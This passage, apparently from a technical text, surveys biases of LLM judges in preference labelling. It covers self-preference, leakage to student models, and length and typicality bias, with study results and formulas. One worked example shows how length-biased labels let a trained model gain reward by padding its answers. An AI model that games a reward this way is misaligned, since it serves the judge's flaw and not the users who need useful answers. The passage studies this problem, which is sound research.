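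Part of the second result may be confusion. A model that got a problem wrong is probably bad at judging any solution to it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. On general-knowledge questions that it had got wrong, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own answers an average of 65% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 42%. Only the 23-point difference counts as self-preference.

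Across 16 models, Roytburg and colleagues found that 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also occurred with other models' wrong answers. When they repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no self-preference, but the larger Qwen models still did. Subtracting the preference for other models' wrong answers may be too strict a control for our purposes. If a judge favours a style that many models share, it will favour their wrong answers too, so the subtraction will remove that bias along with the effect of the judge's confusion.

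A test of newer models found a stronger effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

$$\text{bias}=\text{average rank from the other seven judges}-\text{rank from its own model}.$$

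Each model's ranking of its own answer is compared with the other judges' rankings of the same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed the bias. Ranks are relative, so a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If all eight judges had the same bias, this effect would account for about 0.15 of the 1.22 positions. Naming the models reduced the bias only slightly, and the bias was also present when the judges had no scoring criteria.

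No physicians ranked the answers, so we can't tell from the experiment which judge was right about a particular answer. The experiment also can't separate a preference for familiar style from a mistake that the writer and judge share. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will write that dose and later approve it, even if it doesn't recognise its own writing. Either cause is a problem for a developer who needs accurate labels.

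### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones. The researchers calculated a leakage score from how much each small model's win rate rose when the judge was its teacher, the large model whose answers it was trained on. If two students each won 60% of comparisons with their own teacher as judge and 40% with the other's, the score would be 20%.

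The table shows average scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, grouped by how the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

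Leakage scores were close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where leakage did occur, style was at least part of the cause. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier was right 82.4% of the time about which of three students had written an answer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, one pair's score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

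Labels alone transferred much less of the judge's preferences to the students. When Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written examples and then used the large models only to label preference pairs for DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. The experiment covered one round of training on existing answers, so repeated rounds could transfer more. Still, the result suggests that a developer who uses one model for everything should worry first about the responses it writes.

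Telling GPT-4, the judge, to avoid favouring its own student models did not help. On comparisons that people had also labelled, its mistakes favoured those models by 17.8 points without the instruction and 18.3 with it. Measuring this effect on a separate set of examples and adjusting for it reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

### Length and familiar wording

Some biases have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores after the researchers had matched them with unrelated questions. A simple correction adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

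$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\lambda\,(\ell_1-\ell_2)\big),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the answers. After estimating $\lambda$ from the labels, the developer drops that term and keeps the scores $r$. Li and colleagues report that AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, is much less sensitive to it than the original version. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful detail, and without a separate measure of quality, a correction can't distinguish such detail from padding. Correcting a benchmark also does nothing for a model that has already trained on biased labels.

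Familiar wording is harder to correct because it is harder to see. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators reward typical text, which they measure by how probable it is under a model that has had no preference training:

$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is how useful the answer really is. (The full version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt.) They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers to which human raters had given the same score for correctness. The more typical answer was more likely to get the higher score for helpfulness, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best compromise gives

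$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(v(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose a model knows two equally good jokes and tells one 60% of the time. Training raises that share to 69% if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and to 88% if $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. The model then tells the other joke less often, although no annotator thought it was worse. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be plugged directly into this formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. They support the direction of the effect but not a particular size.

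This bias is not specific to model judges. In four more datasets, including one that GPT-4 labelled, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, so some typical answers may simply have been better. Still, replacing a model judge with people may not remove the bias.

Models can also lose variety outside preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some models lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, and finds that models can also be more varied than their target data. Much of the lost variety seems recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, they measured 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as when they asked for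 a single answer.

### Agreement with people

Supporters of model labels can reasonably reply that a good model often agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another on which answer is better. Rankings can match even more closely. Li and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a model as judge, and human votes on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. If model labels are as good as human ones and cost a hundredth as much, supporters see little reason to worry about their biases.

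The trouble is that an agreement rate counts mistakes without showing whether they have a pattern. Imagine pairs in which one answer is better by a fixed amount. It is also longer than the other in half the pairs and shorter in the rest, again by a fixed amount. One judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. Another picks it 95% of the time when it is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter. Both agree with the truth on 80% of pairs, but their labels teach different rewards:

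| Judge's mistakes | Agreement | Reward for better quality | Reward for greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Biased towards length | 80% | 1.78 | 1.16 |

With the biased labels, a model gains more reward by adding twice the fixed amount of length (2.3) than by writing the better answer (1.78). Adding length gains it no reward with the random labels.

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but it only makes the estimate of the reward for length more precise. Repeated voting, as in Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, can make a bias worse. If each of 32 votes independently has a 55% chance of going to the longer of two equally good answers, the majority will choose it about 71% of the time. Shuffling the answers cancels a bias towards the first position, but there is no similar way to swap their lengths.

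A biased filter can also remove rare material that random mistakes would leave in. In simulations with simple distributions, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* used a biased reference to decide which samples to keep. The spread of one distribution fell from about 2.0 to 0.24, even though earlier data stayed in the dataset. Without the filter, the spread stayed near its original level.

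The translation experiments show that this distinction matters in practice. Kovacs and colleagues found that metrics correlated weakly with human ratings even where choosing translations with a single metric brought no improvement. Picking the highest-scoring of 128 candidates can work badly even when the metric is right more often than not, because the highest score often goes to a translation the metric overrates.

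Using several judges helps when their biases differ, as it did for translation metrics. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different families, which should reduce self-preference because each judge favours a different answer. But a panel can't cancel a bias that its members share, and they may well all prefer long or typical answers. Olmo 3's off-policy pairs avoid judges by always preferring the larger model's response to the smaller one's, but this also rewards any habit that distinguishes the larger model, useful or not.

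Back-translation involves no preference labels, so its failures don't show what can go wrong with them. Research on translation metrics applies in part, mainly by showing that a score is much weaker evidence once it has influenced the system, and that a related score may be little better. That research on its own would not have revealed self-preference or preference leakage, which arise only when the judge is a model that also generates text. Nor could it have predicted how far a small bias can shift a model's behavior. A metric used to choose among 128 translations can at worst select the worst one, but a reward can train a model to write answers longer than any the judge has compared.
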